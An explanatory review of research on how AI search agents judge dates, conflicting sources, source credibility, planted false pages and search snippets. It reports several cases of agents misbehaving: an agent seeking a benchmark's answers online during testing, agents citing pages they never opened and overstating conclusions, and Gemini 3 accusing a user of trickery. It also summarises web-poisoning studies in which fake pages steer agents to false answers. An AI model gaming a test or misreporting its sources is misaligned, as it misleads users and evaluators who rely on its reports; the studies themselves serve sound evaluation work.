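Google's Gemini 3 had a similar problem in November 2025. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release, it refused to accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its main training data ended in 2024, that it initially had no internet connection, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could look up the date, it apologized and told him it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*,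 a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The model's reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

These anecdotes involve models that newer ones have replaced. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides the best systematic measurement. It tested whether models can tell real scientific references from invented ones. Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged as invented 41.1% of the real papers in the main test set, nearly all published between 2021 and 2023, and 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers.

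Two models with later cutoffs did far better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3%. These models may have learned to be more careful about unfamiliar papers or may have seen these papers in training, and the researchers can't fully separate the two explanations. The percentages also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

On the main test set, GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups per reference wrongly flagged 47.8% of the real papers as fake, slightly more than it did without lookups. It tended to call a paper fake as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database has gaps and recent papers can take time to appear. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a paper only if all the databases lack it or if its details contradict a record. Similarly, an agent that finds no report of a news event in one search should say so or search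 again, rather than conclude that the event never took place.

Reminding the models of their cutoff also reduced the false alarms, but mostly because they declined to judge more often. That is still an improvement for an agent that can search, because being undecided is a reason to search. But the reminder depends on an accurate cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models seem to have more than one partial cutoff, perhaps from different stages of training, and that some state a cutoff that is too early. An agent therefore can't use its cutoff to test whether a date is plausible.

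### Telling the model what day it is

Putting today's date in the prompt, the obvious remedy, works less well than one might expect. Many products already do this in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's present in two ways. They asked for the current year directly, and they also had the model continue phrases like "In 2024 there". If the next word is "was", the model is treating 2024 as past, and if it is "will", as future. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the answer to the direct question 94.6% of the time, but it shifted the year implied by the verbs only 1.7% of the time. A model could therefore name the right year and still write about last year as if it lay ahead. The study used fairly small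 open models, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones.

Including a date in the question can change a model's answer. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models, without search, on Vietnam's merger of its 63 provinces into 34, which took effect on July 1, 2025. They asked which province an old address is in. At least 20 models knew about the merger, but 14 of those gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to questions without a date. Adding a date raised that share to 100% for some of them.

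The researchers then used 80 addresses to compare places to put the date. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning on and "as of" and the date at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. This was a small follow-up with one run per model, but the fix takes almost no effort. A developer can have the program rewrite "What is the parking fee in Aldermere?" as "As of December 5, 2026, what is the parking fee in Aldermere?"

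Relative dates need the same treatment. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tests agents on questions with phrases like "yesterday" and "past 7 days". Its answer key is a set of programs that use the clock to turn each phrase into calendar dates, then read the answer from a live website. The agents had the current time in their system prompt, but Phan and Nguyen note that the agents reverted to past dates from retrieved pages. An agent that converts "yesterday" to "December 4, 2026" before its first search can compare those pages with a fixed date.

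A date in the prompt can also have side effects. *Dating the Model* (2026) put a line with the current date above test questions, including ones whose answers don't depend on time. Phan and Nguyen report that changing only that date moved scores on such tests by up to 14 points. Developers who compare two versions of an agent should therefore give both the same date.

Knowing the date doesn't tell a model what has changed. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna that it was August 8, 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but the model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

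## How agents weigh sources that contradict each other

Comparing publication dates settles a disagreement only when one of the texts is out of date. Suppose a motoring blog gives June 1 as the start of Aldermere's new parking fee, the council's page gives July 1, and both appeared in the same week. The agent has to check that both are about the same fee, then decide which source to believe.

### Five kinds of disagreement

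In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted the ways search results can differ into five kinds and proposed a response to each. The last column shows how many of the 458 questions in their dataset are of each kind.

| Kind | Example | Suitable response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The Titanic sailed in "April 1912" or on "10th April 1912" | Answer directly | 161 |
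| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | A wrong release date for a television season | Ignore the wrong source | 5 |

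The misinformation example looks like a mix-up of two true dates. The fifth season of *Prison Break* began on April 4, 2017 and ended on May 30, and one page gave May 30 as the release date. One model combined the two dates, answering that the season premiered on April 4 and was released on May 30.

Cattan and colleagues took their questions from collections that tend to produce disagreement, so their counts don't show how common each kind of disagreement is on the web. For most questions they used Google's top ten results, but the snippets often lacked the context needed to tell a real conflict from an apparent one. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars. The researchers therefore added a longer passage from each page.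 Two annotators labeled every question separately and then settled their differences, and a third checked the result.

Five models then classified the type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate at 65.3%, while Qwen 2.5 72B scored 53.1%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35.2%.

The models also wrote answers, and another model judged whether each answer took the suitable form. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% did. On average, telling the model the correct kind of conflict raised this share by 24 percentage points, and having it name the kind itself in a separate step before answering raised it by 9. The gain was largest for conflicting opinions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode described the debate properly in 36.2% of its answers at first and in 73.3% after naming the conflict itself. On questions with no conflict, the extra step lowered its score from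 78.4% to 74.7%.

Knowing the correct kind of conflict didn't make the models better at finding the right fact. The share of answers that contained it changed by less than one percentage point. Developers can therefore have an agent identify the kind of conflict to improve how it presents a disagreement, but they shouldn't expect it to pick the right date more often.

These models are now old, and current ones probably score higher. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, built a later test with the same five kinds of conflict and 736 questions, including 128 for which the retrieved pages didn't support any answer. They trained four open models further on examples to write a verdict on each page, name the kind of conflict, and then answer or decline. The F1 score for declining was at most 0.429 before this training and at least 0.826 after it. But the training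 did not consistently make the models better at choosing the correct answer when there was one.

Prompts alone had a weaker effect. Three of the untrained models declined none of the 128 unanswerable questions when asked to take notes on each page before answering. With worked examples in the prompt, they each declined between 32 and 85. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so stronger ones may need less help.

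### Which sources models favor

When two pages contradict each other, the publisher's name may be the only basis for choosing between them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how much that name matters. They created 7,440 pairs of contradictory but equally plausible facts about invented people, buildings, companies and events, such as two dates of birth for the same person. The sources were also invented, and included government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

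The researchers gave 13 open-weight models both versions and asked them to choose answer A or B. They did this once without sources and once with them, and calculated:

```
source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)
```

P(A) is the probability the model assigns to answer A. Suppose it assigns 50% when it sees no sources, and 62% when a government agency supports A and a social media account supports B. Its preference for the government on this pair is the difference, 12 points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders, because models often favor an option for its position, and averaged the results over all the pairs.

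All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either of the other two. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

In the comparison without sources, nothing in the text showed which version was right, so a careful model would decline to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%, with an average of 59.4%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

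Newer models have strong source preferences too, at least when they choose products, hotels and scientific papers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on live web searches. They compared pairs of results where one met exactly one fewer of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a site the agent favored and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, this fell to 2%.

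These percentages may not apply to factual conflicts, because choosing a hotel is different from choosing between two dates. The preference weakened when the researchers supplied information missing from the search results. This suggests that the agents had filled the gaps with assumptions about the site, and an agent that reads only snippets has many such gaps.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to learn its preferences. Schuster and colleagues asked this question for 195 combinations of model and source types. In 38 of them, the model's stated preference was clearly the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between facts.

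Telling a model to ignore which outlet published an article doesn't reliably work. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles on each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little to reduce the effect and sometimes increased it.

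### When a weak source repeats itself

Models' preference for official sources is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's claim with a contradictory claim from social media, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table gives the average change in the models' source preference.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
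| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the claim | 33.9 |
| One account, with the same claim printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, named together above a single copy | 6.2 |

When the social media claim appeared twice, every model switched to it from the government's claim, even if both copies came from the same account. When a single copy appeared under two accounts, the models still favored the government's claim. They responded strongly to the number of times a claim appeared and only weakly to the number of sources behind it.

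A model can even switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when other sources contradict it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. In a further test, accuracy kept falling as more agents gave the wrong answer, but it fell less for facts on which the model also answered related questions consistently.

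Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small model, using an unchanged copy of it as a teacher. The training minimized this quantity:

```
loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition)
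     + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student, when a claim appears twice, to give the answer the teacher gives when it appears once.

Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came when a government claim was tested against a repeated claim with no source, where the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. The training data included only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to types of source the model hadn't been trained on.

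The experiment used short tables of facts and forced the model to answer without reasoning first, so the effect may be smaller in agents that reason. Deleting duplicates before the model reads them would also have worked in this simple setting. Finding duplicates is harder on the web, because copied stories are often reworded, and publishers of two pages with the same wording may still have checked the fact separately.

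### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that Aldermere's council gives July 1 as the start of the new fee and three blogs give June 1. One of the two dates must be right, and the agent has no prior reason to favor either. Assume also that the council's page is right 95% of the time and each blog 70% of the time, whichever date is true. Dividing a source's chance of being right by its chance of being wrong gives the odds in favor of its date. If the sources are independent, the agent can multiply these odds:

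```
council's page, for July 1:             0.95 / 0.05      = 19
one blog, for June 1:                   0.70 / 0.30      =  2.3
three independent blogs, for June 1:   (0.70 / 0.30)^3   = 12.7
four independent blogs, for June 1:    (0.70 / 0.30)^4   = 29.6
```

With three independent blogs, July 1 is still ahead, but only by 19 to 12.7, or about 1.5 to 1, which gives it a probability of 60%. A fourth would put June 1 ahead by about 1.6 to 1. If all the blogs copied one story, they count as a single source no matter how many there are, and July 1 leads by 8.1 to 1, a probability of 89%.

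Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a mistake in one source doesn't make mistakes in the others more likely. This condition applies to the council as well as the blogs. If the bloggers took their date from an old version of the council's page, they aren't independent of the council, even though they now contradict it.

Usually the agent can't tell whether the blogs copied each other. If there is an even chance that they all repeat one story, the odds for June 1 are only 3.2 to 1 with three blogs and 3.1 to 1 with four. The fourth blog adds no support because each additional page that agrees also makes copying more likely. Tracing the blogs to their source would therefore help more than finding a fifth. A credit to another outlet, a shared quotation or the same unusual mistake can reveal a common origin. In the United Airlines case, a newsletter's summary on Bloomberg came from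 the old Tribune article, though it might have looked like independent confirmation.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed accuracy rates, which an agent never knows precisely. If each blog were right 75% of the time, three would be enough to outweigh the council. If the council were right 99% of the time, it would take six blogs, each right 70% of the time, to outweigh it.

Allowing only two possible dates also makes independent agreement look weaker than it often is. If there were ten equally likely wrong dates, two bloggers working separately would rarely make the same mistake, and two who agreed would outweigh the council by about 2.9 to 1. But mistakes about dates often follow a pattern. Two reporters can independently confuse the day of a vote with the day a fee takes effect, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

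### Judging a site from outside

An agent still has to estimate how reliable an unfamiliar site is. In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students do this on the live web.

In one task, the participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Many of the historians considered both sites reliable, and 60% of the students chose the College, citing its logo, its .org address, and the abstract and references in its article.

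The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average and searched for what others had written about the organization. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the fact-checkers opened new tabs beside the original page instead of reading further down it. One checker spent eight seconds on the page, then found a Wikipedia entry that explained the split and linked to a Boston Globe story.

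The method also helped reveal who was behind minimumwage.com, whose parent organization, the Employment Policies Institute, described its research as nonpartisan. Every fact-checker discovered that a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels was behind both. Only six of the ten historians and 40% of the students found this, even after being prompted to find out who was behind the site. One historian tried to look outside the site, but her searches returned only pages from the organization she was investigating.

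To find out who funds or owns a publisher, an agent should search for the publisher's name with a word such as "funding" or "owner", and give little weight to the publisher's description of itself. This takes one or two extra searches, and a developer can store the result for later questions. The agent should also check whether the outside reports share an origin, since ten articles that repeat one accusation count as one source.

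The study was small, and the researchers chose some sites because those sites concealed their interests. It is therefore better evidence that outside checks expose misleading sites than that every site needs an outside check.

### Official bodies and their limits

Ranking sources by type, with official bodies at the top, is a quick rule that often works. An official body usually knows what it has decided, and newspapers and blogs often get their information from it. If they disagree with it about the decision, the most likely explanation is that they made a mistake. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but don't think one ranking can suit every context.

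There are reasons to be cautious about official sources. Industries can lobby or capture the agencies that are supposed to regulate them. Institutions can also reproduce social inequalities, and a person from a marginalized group may then be more credible than the official account. Expertise can matter more than the type of source. In a 1951 experiment, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

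An agent can resolve much of this disagreement by separating an organization's record of its own actions from its claims about anything else. The minutes of Aldermere's council are the best evidence of what it voted for on March 3. They are much weaker evidence that the higher fee reduced traffic, because the council may have measured traffic incorrectly and has a reason to exaggerate the reduction. An independent traffic study would be a better source on the fee's effect, even if a blog published it.

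Official pages can also be out of date, like the PayPal article that misled GPT-5.6 Luna, so an agent should check a page's date before trusting it over newer reports.

Sometimes the official document doesn't contain the answer. In another task set by Wineburg and McGrew, participants had to find out who paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure. One historian spent nearly three minutes reading the original court brief and failed to find the answer. The brief was a primary document for the legal arguments but not for the funding, and it never named the funder. A fact-checker found the answer in under a minute on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the Washington Post.

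Finally, an official-sounding name is easy to invent, and it can be enough to make a model prefer a source. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked government agencies first even though none of them existed. Models can also fail to recognize a real source under another name. In one test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name and 53% when it saw the account's handle on X. An agent should confirm that a web address belongs to the organization the page claims to represent before treating the page as official.

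A source's credibility also depends on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics, but only 19% for computer vision. The models adjusted less to the topic when choosing between news outlets, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

### Content farms and search results

An agent that favors authoritative sources must first select them from the search results. Anthropic described a failure at this stage in its June 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Anthropic*. Human testers noticed that early versions of Anthropic's research agents consistently chose content farms, which mass-produce pages designed to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs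 and personal blogs.

This is consistent with the preference for institutions that Schuster and colleagues measured. The models they tested saw both claims side by side with the sources clearly named, whereas a research agent has to choose a few pages from a long list. A content farm's page can match the wording of a question more closely than a law or a scientific paper does, so it can reach the top of the results even if it is inaccurate.

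The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study read the snippets and addresses in search results before opening anything, and sometimes looked through the second and third pages of results. In the tenure task, one spent nearly 20 seconds on the list and skipped the first three results, which were all connected to the organization that had funded the lawsuit. Fact-checkers took longer than students on average to find the funder (2 minutes and 8 seconds, compared with 1 minute and 42 seconds), but scored higher on average for the quality of their sources and checking (3.6 out of 4, compared with 2.3).

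Anthropic reported that adding rules about source quality to the agents' prompts helped, though the passage Willison quotes gives no measurements. Khan and colleagues offer some evidence that instructions work better when they tell a model what to look for rather than what to ignore. Their instruction to disregard news outlets failed, but when they told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

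A useful rule for dates would therefore give the agent specific instructions, such as to look for the record of the body that made the decision, count pages with a common origin once, and report the conflict if neither date is clearly better supported. Anthropic includes personal blogs among its better sources, which is a reason not to exclude whole types of site. An engineer's blog, for example, may contain the original account of a software failure, which fifty content farms then rewrote.

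## When a false page ranks first

The first search result can be false because of a mistake, a hoax or an attempt to manipulate search results. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang et al., 2026) describes a March 2026 television investigation in which several chatbots recommended a nonexistent fitness tracker after fake reviews of it appeared online. A careful agent would look for other pages that confirm or contradict such a claim, but experiments from 2026 show that agents often don't.

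### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web so that they would know which pages were true. They had GPT-5 generate four invented worlds, with their own laws, companies and events, described in 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They prepared 587 questions, leaving out any that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, so that the agents had to rely on what they read.

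For each question, an agent had up to 100 rounds of tool use, in which it could run searches that returned ten results each and open the articles. Six OpenAI models answered every question ten times under normal conditions and ten more times with one convincing false article as the first result of their first search. The true articles remained available.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles on different sites gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million and cited a study that didn't exist. GPT-4o ran one search, read the false article and answered $8.7 million, with a stated confidence of 90%. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

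| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is based on 5,870 answers, and the drops were consistent across the four worlds.

The agents hardly searched more when their sources disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. Long searches didn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-5 made 162 calls to put together one timeline and still got the order of events wrong. On another question, o1 made ten calls and replied that the data was incomplete, although several articles contained what it needed.

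The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so it would have been a poor way to catch the errors. They made these errors despite instructions to be skeptical and compare several sources.

### Whether the ranking is to blame

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat a high rank as evidence that a page is true. They call this a hypothesis because they only put the false article first. Their experiment shows that one false article in first place is enough to mislead an agent, but it doesn't show whether the article would have done less harm in eighth place.

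In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position of misleading documents in search results. They gave 100 tasks to two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models, and added documents supporting a false conclusion to the results. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of their reports when the documents were at the top of the list, 65.5% when they were spread through it, and 64.5% when they were at the bottom.

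In *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also found no clear effect of position when they hid one useful document among as many as 30 unhelpful ones. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that models trust a page because it ranks first. Rank probably still matters in practice, since it affects which pages an agent reads.

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, whether a false document was present mattered far more than its position. No agent reached the false conclusions without the added documents. Agents adopted them in 54.7% of reports when one document was added and in 61.0% when three were added. Some of the conclusions were about things that don't exist, such as an invented feature of a chemistry program, so an agent might have found no page that directly denied them.

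Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents, so the same model could reject a document in a separate check but accept its conclusion during a long research task.

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a false claim early has more chances to find evidence against it, so claims found late need a separate check.

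Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files, which may have made it rely on them more.

### People and newer models

Shah and Ozgur also tested people, who got 98% of the questions right without the false article and 93% with it. This comparison used only 50 questions from one world. Each question came up in both conditions, apparently for the same person, who may have remembered the answer. The result shows that the articles contained enough evidence to answer the questions, which is all the researchers claim.

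The study has other limits. Its generated articles are probably more uniform than real web pages. Two of the models scored almost zero even without the false article, so something else also made the task hard. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks. One task was to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain day and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent could find the answer by combining several business records. *DRNOISE* then added one document that directly named the wrong supplier, without forcing it to the top of the results. The last column shows how often a model switched to the false answer on tasks it had solved without the added document.

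| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, although it also found at least one true record in every run. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, along with the false document, it solved 91 of the 100 tasks, so it could evidently weigh the evidence but often stopped searching before it had enough.

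The design favors the false document, because no true record states the answer directly. When the researchers replaced some of the records with a report that stated it directly, GPT-5.4's score with the false document present rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. Many questions about dates are more like this easier version, since a council or court usually states the date somewhere.

*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of why a generous search limit doesn't help. Suppose the agent needs *m* more steps to find the evidence against a false claim. Before each step, there is a probability *s* that it stops and accepts the claim. Then:

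```
P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m
```

If the agent needs four steps and has a 20% chance of stopping before each, it gives the false answer 59% of the time. Raising its limit from 10 searches to 100 doesn't change that rate. Halving the chance of stopping reduces it to 34%.

Bi and colleagues tested ten agents on shopping questions whose search results included pages promoting invented brands. Even strong 2026 models often recommended a fake brand after seeing one of these pages. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 30% to 52% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33% to 48%, depending on how well supported the false claims appeared. These figures include weak endorsements such as "worth considering", so they don't directly measure how often agents would get facts wrong.

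### Scores on SealQA

The experiments so far used false pages made by researchers. SealQA, a test by Pham and colleagues, instead uses questions for which ordinary web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Its hardest set, Seal-0, has 111 questions. The researchers kept a question only if several models, including GPT-4.1, failed it in all 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 later scored 43.2% with search.

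*Glasseek* (2026) lists more recent scores on Seal-0:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% |

The ranking is only rough, because one question changes a score by almost a percentage point and the scores come from different test setups. The Claude and GPT models date from 2025, so the newest versions may do considerably better.

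Agents can also find a benchmark's answers online. *Glasseek* reports that one agent tried to reach such material in 11.2% of its runs on a different test, BrowseComp. The agent's score fell from 63.4% to 58.3% with access blocked. *Glasseek* used similar blocks to measure the DeepSeek and GLM scores in the table, but took the other three scores from earlier reports.

People find these questions hard too. Five researchers each tried 50 questions from a larger SealQA set, with up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% correct, and the best reached 64.0%. When they received one page with the right answer and four misleading ones, the average rose only to 50.4%. This is far below the 93% in Shah and Ozgur's human test, which suggests that real conflicts can be much harder to resolve than those created by a single planted article.

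### When to search again

An agent needs a rule for when to keep searching, because its own sense of having enough evidence is unreliable. No claim should rest on one page, unless that page is the primary document for a decision its publisher made:

```
For each claim the answer depends on:
  1. If the primary document states it, accept it.
  2. If two independent sources state it and no source
     contradicts it, accept it.
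  3. Otherwise, search again and trace the claim to its origin.
  4. If the search limit runs out, report it as unconfirmed.
```

Suppose the first result for Aldermere gives October 1 as the start of the new parking fee, citing a late amendment, while other pages give July 1. The agent should first search for the start date without using "October 1", since that phrase would favor pages that repeat the claim. Next, it should search for the amendment. If the council passed one, it should appear in the council's records, and the first result may be the only page that is up to date. If the agent finds no trace of the amendment, it shouldn't use the October date. In Shah and Ozgur's example, a search for the study behind the $8.7 million figure would have found no other article that supported it.

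Several of these experiments tested parts of the rule, but none tested all of it. Zhu and colleagues told agents to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. In DeerFlow, this instruction reduced the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

Specific instructions can work better than general ones. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100, while two more specific instructions, which told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 64 and 67. The researchers wrote those two knowing what kind of false document the agent would meet, so the instructions may work less well against other kinds.

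Bi and colleagues found that a warning about unreliable pages increased the share of runs with a successful independent check from about 2% to 17%. The benefit varied widely among agents. Kimi K3 recommended fake brands in 32–38% of cases without the warning and 11–24% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved. On average, the warning added 1.8 tool calls and about 25% more tokens per question, and it made all ten agents' answers slightly less useful.

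A developer can also enforce the rule in the program that runs the agent. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a team of agents. The program normally withholds the tool for writing the final report until two reviewers have confirmed the answer and the team has a task to look for an alternative answer. A failed check can start a new search. The team answered 82.6% of 830 hard research questions correctly, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower without these checks.

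Part of that gain may come from the extra computing. Three runs without the checks, combined by majority vote, scored 79.9% and used fewer tokens than one full run. The test also contained no planted false pages. But Yoon and colleagues also think checking candidate answers matters because in 58% of the questions that GPT-5 got wrong on BrowseComp, the right answer had already appeared during the run.

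A second check is less useful if it relies on the same sources. Zhu and colleagues had another agent review each finished report claim by claim. This agent searched the same collection, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them. After the review, the false conclusion remained in 20% to 58% of reports. Combining the review with the earlier instruction worked best for two models, but for the third, the false conclusion remained in 62% of reports, more than with either method alone.

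The rule also needs a limit on searches. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced agents' search results with generated documents of controlled quality. When every document appeared to come from an unreliable site, GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort used up its 100 tool calls without answering on 62.7% of questions, compared with 32.0% when the sites looked trustworthy. Search-R1, a smaller agent, kept answering as if nothing had changed. An agent that reports a claim as unconfirmed after a few well-chosen searches would be more useful than either.

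## Answering from snippets without opening the page

An agent that needs more evidence can send another query or open a page it has already found. Often it does neither and answers from the snippets, citing pages it never opened.

### What a snippet leaves out

A snippet can match the page word for word and still produce a wrong date. Suppose a search on Aldermere's parking fee returns this extract from a Courier article:

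```
...the transport committee approved the $3 fee, with a start
date of June 1...
```

The next sentence in the article is "The full council later moved the start to July 1." An agent that reads only the snippet would answer June 1, even though the page it cites gives the correct date.

A snippet can mislead just as badly by leaving out other context. A row from a table, such as "Parking 412 386", can't be interpreted without the headings that give the years and units. An article may mention "parking income of $1.2 million" three paragraphs after the only reference to the year. Newspapers often put correction notices at the top or bottom of a page, so a snippet from the middle can include a vote count that the newspaper has since corrected.

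How often snippets contain the current fact depends on the subject. Walters and colleagues checked the search results for 223 facts that had changed since mid-February 2026. At least one snippet had the current fact for 91% of recent deaths, 90% of financial facts and 72% of athletes' transfers, but for only 8% of new clauses in US drug labels. For 70% of the transfers, at least one snippet gave the old club.

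Agents can also miss details that appear in the snippets. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran GPT-5.4 on 100 SealQA questions with three search services. One question was about how many seasons of a television show the singer Blake Shelton won between 2015 and 2023. One snippet listed all five wins from those years, but others gave his lifetime total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening any pages. On another question, about the longest continuous border, it chose Canada and the United States from the top result, although lower snippets included the word "continuous" and gave Kazakhstan and Russia.

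### How often agents open the pages they cite

The most detailed figures come from a study of exaggeration. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often research reports draw conclusions stronger than their sources justify. They gave seven systems 125 questions from four existing test sets, and scored each report in four steps:

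1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually six or seven.
2. For each conclusion, one agent looks through the full text of every cited page for supporting evidence, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point sit side by side.
4. GPT-5 scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence.

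A conclusion scores 1 if it needs no change, 2 if it needs only an added caveat, 3 if its scope or certainty has to change, 4 if it needs substantial narrowing or a mixed verdict, and 5 if the evidence requires a different conclusion. The researchers consider conclusions that score 3 or higher materially overstated.

These are the results for ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research:

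| System | Cited pages opened | Conclusions materially overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 169 of 611 (28%) | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 of 496 (19%) | 29% |
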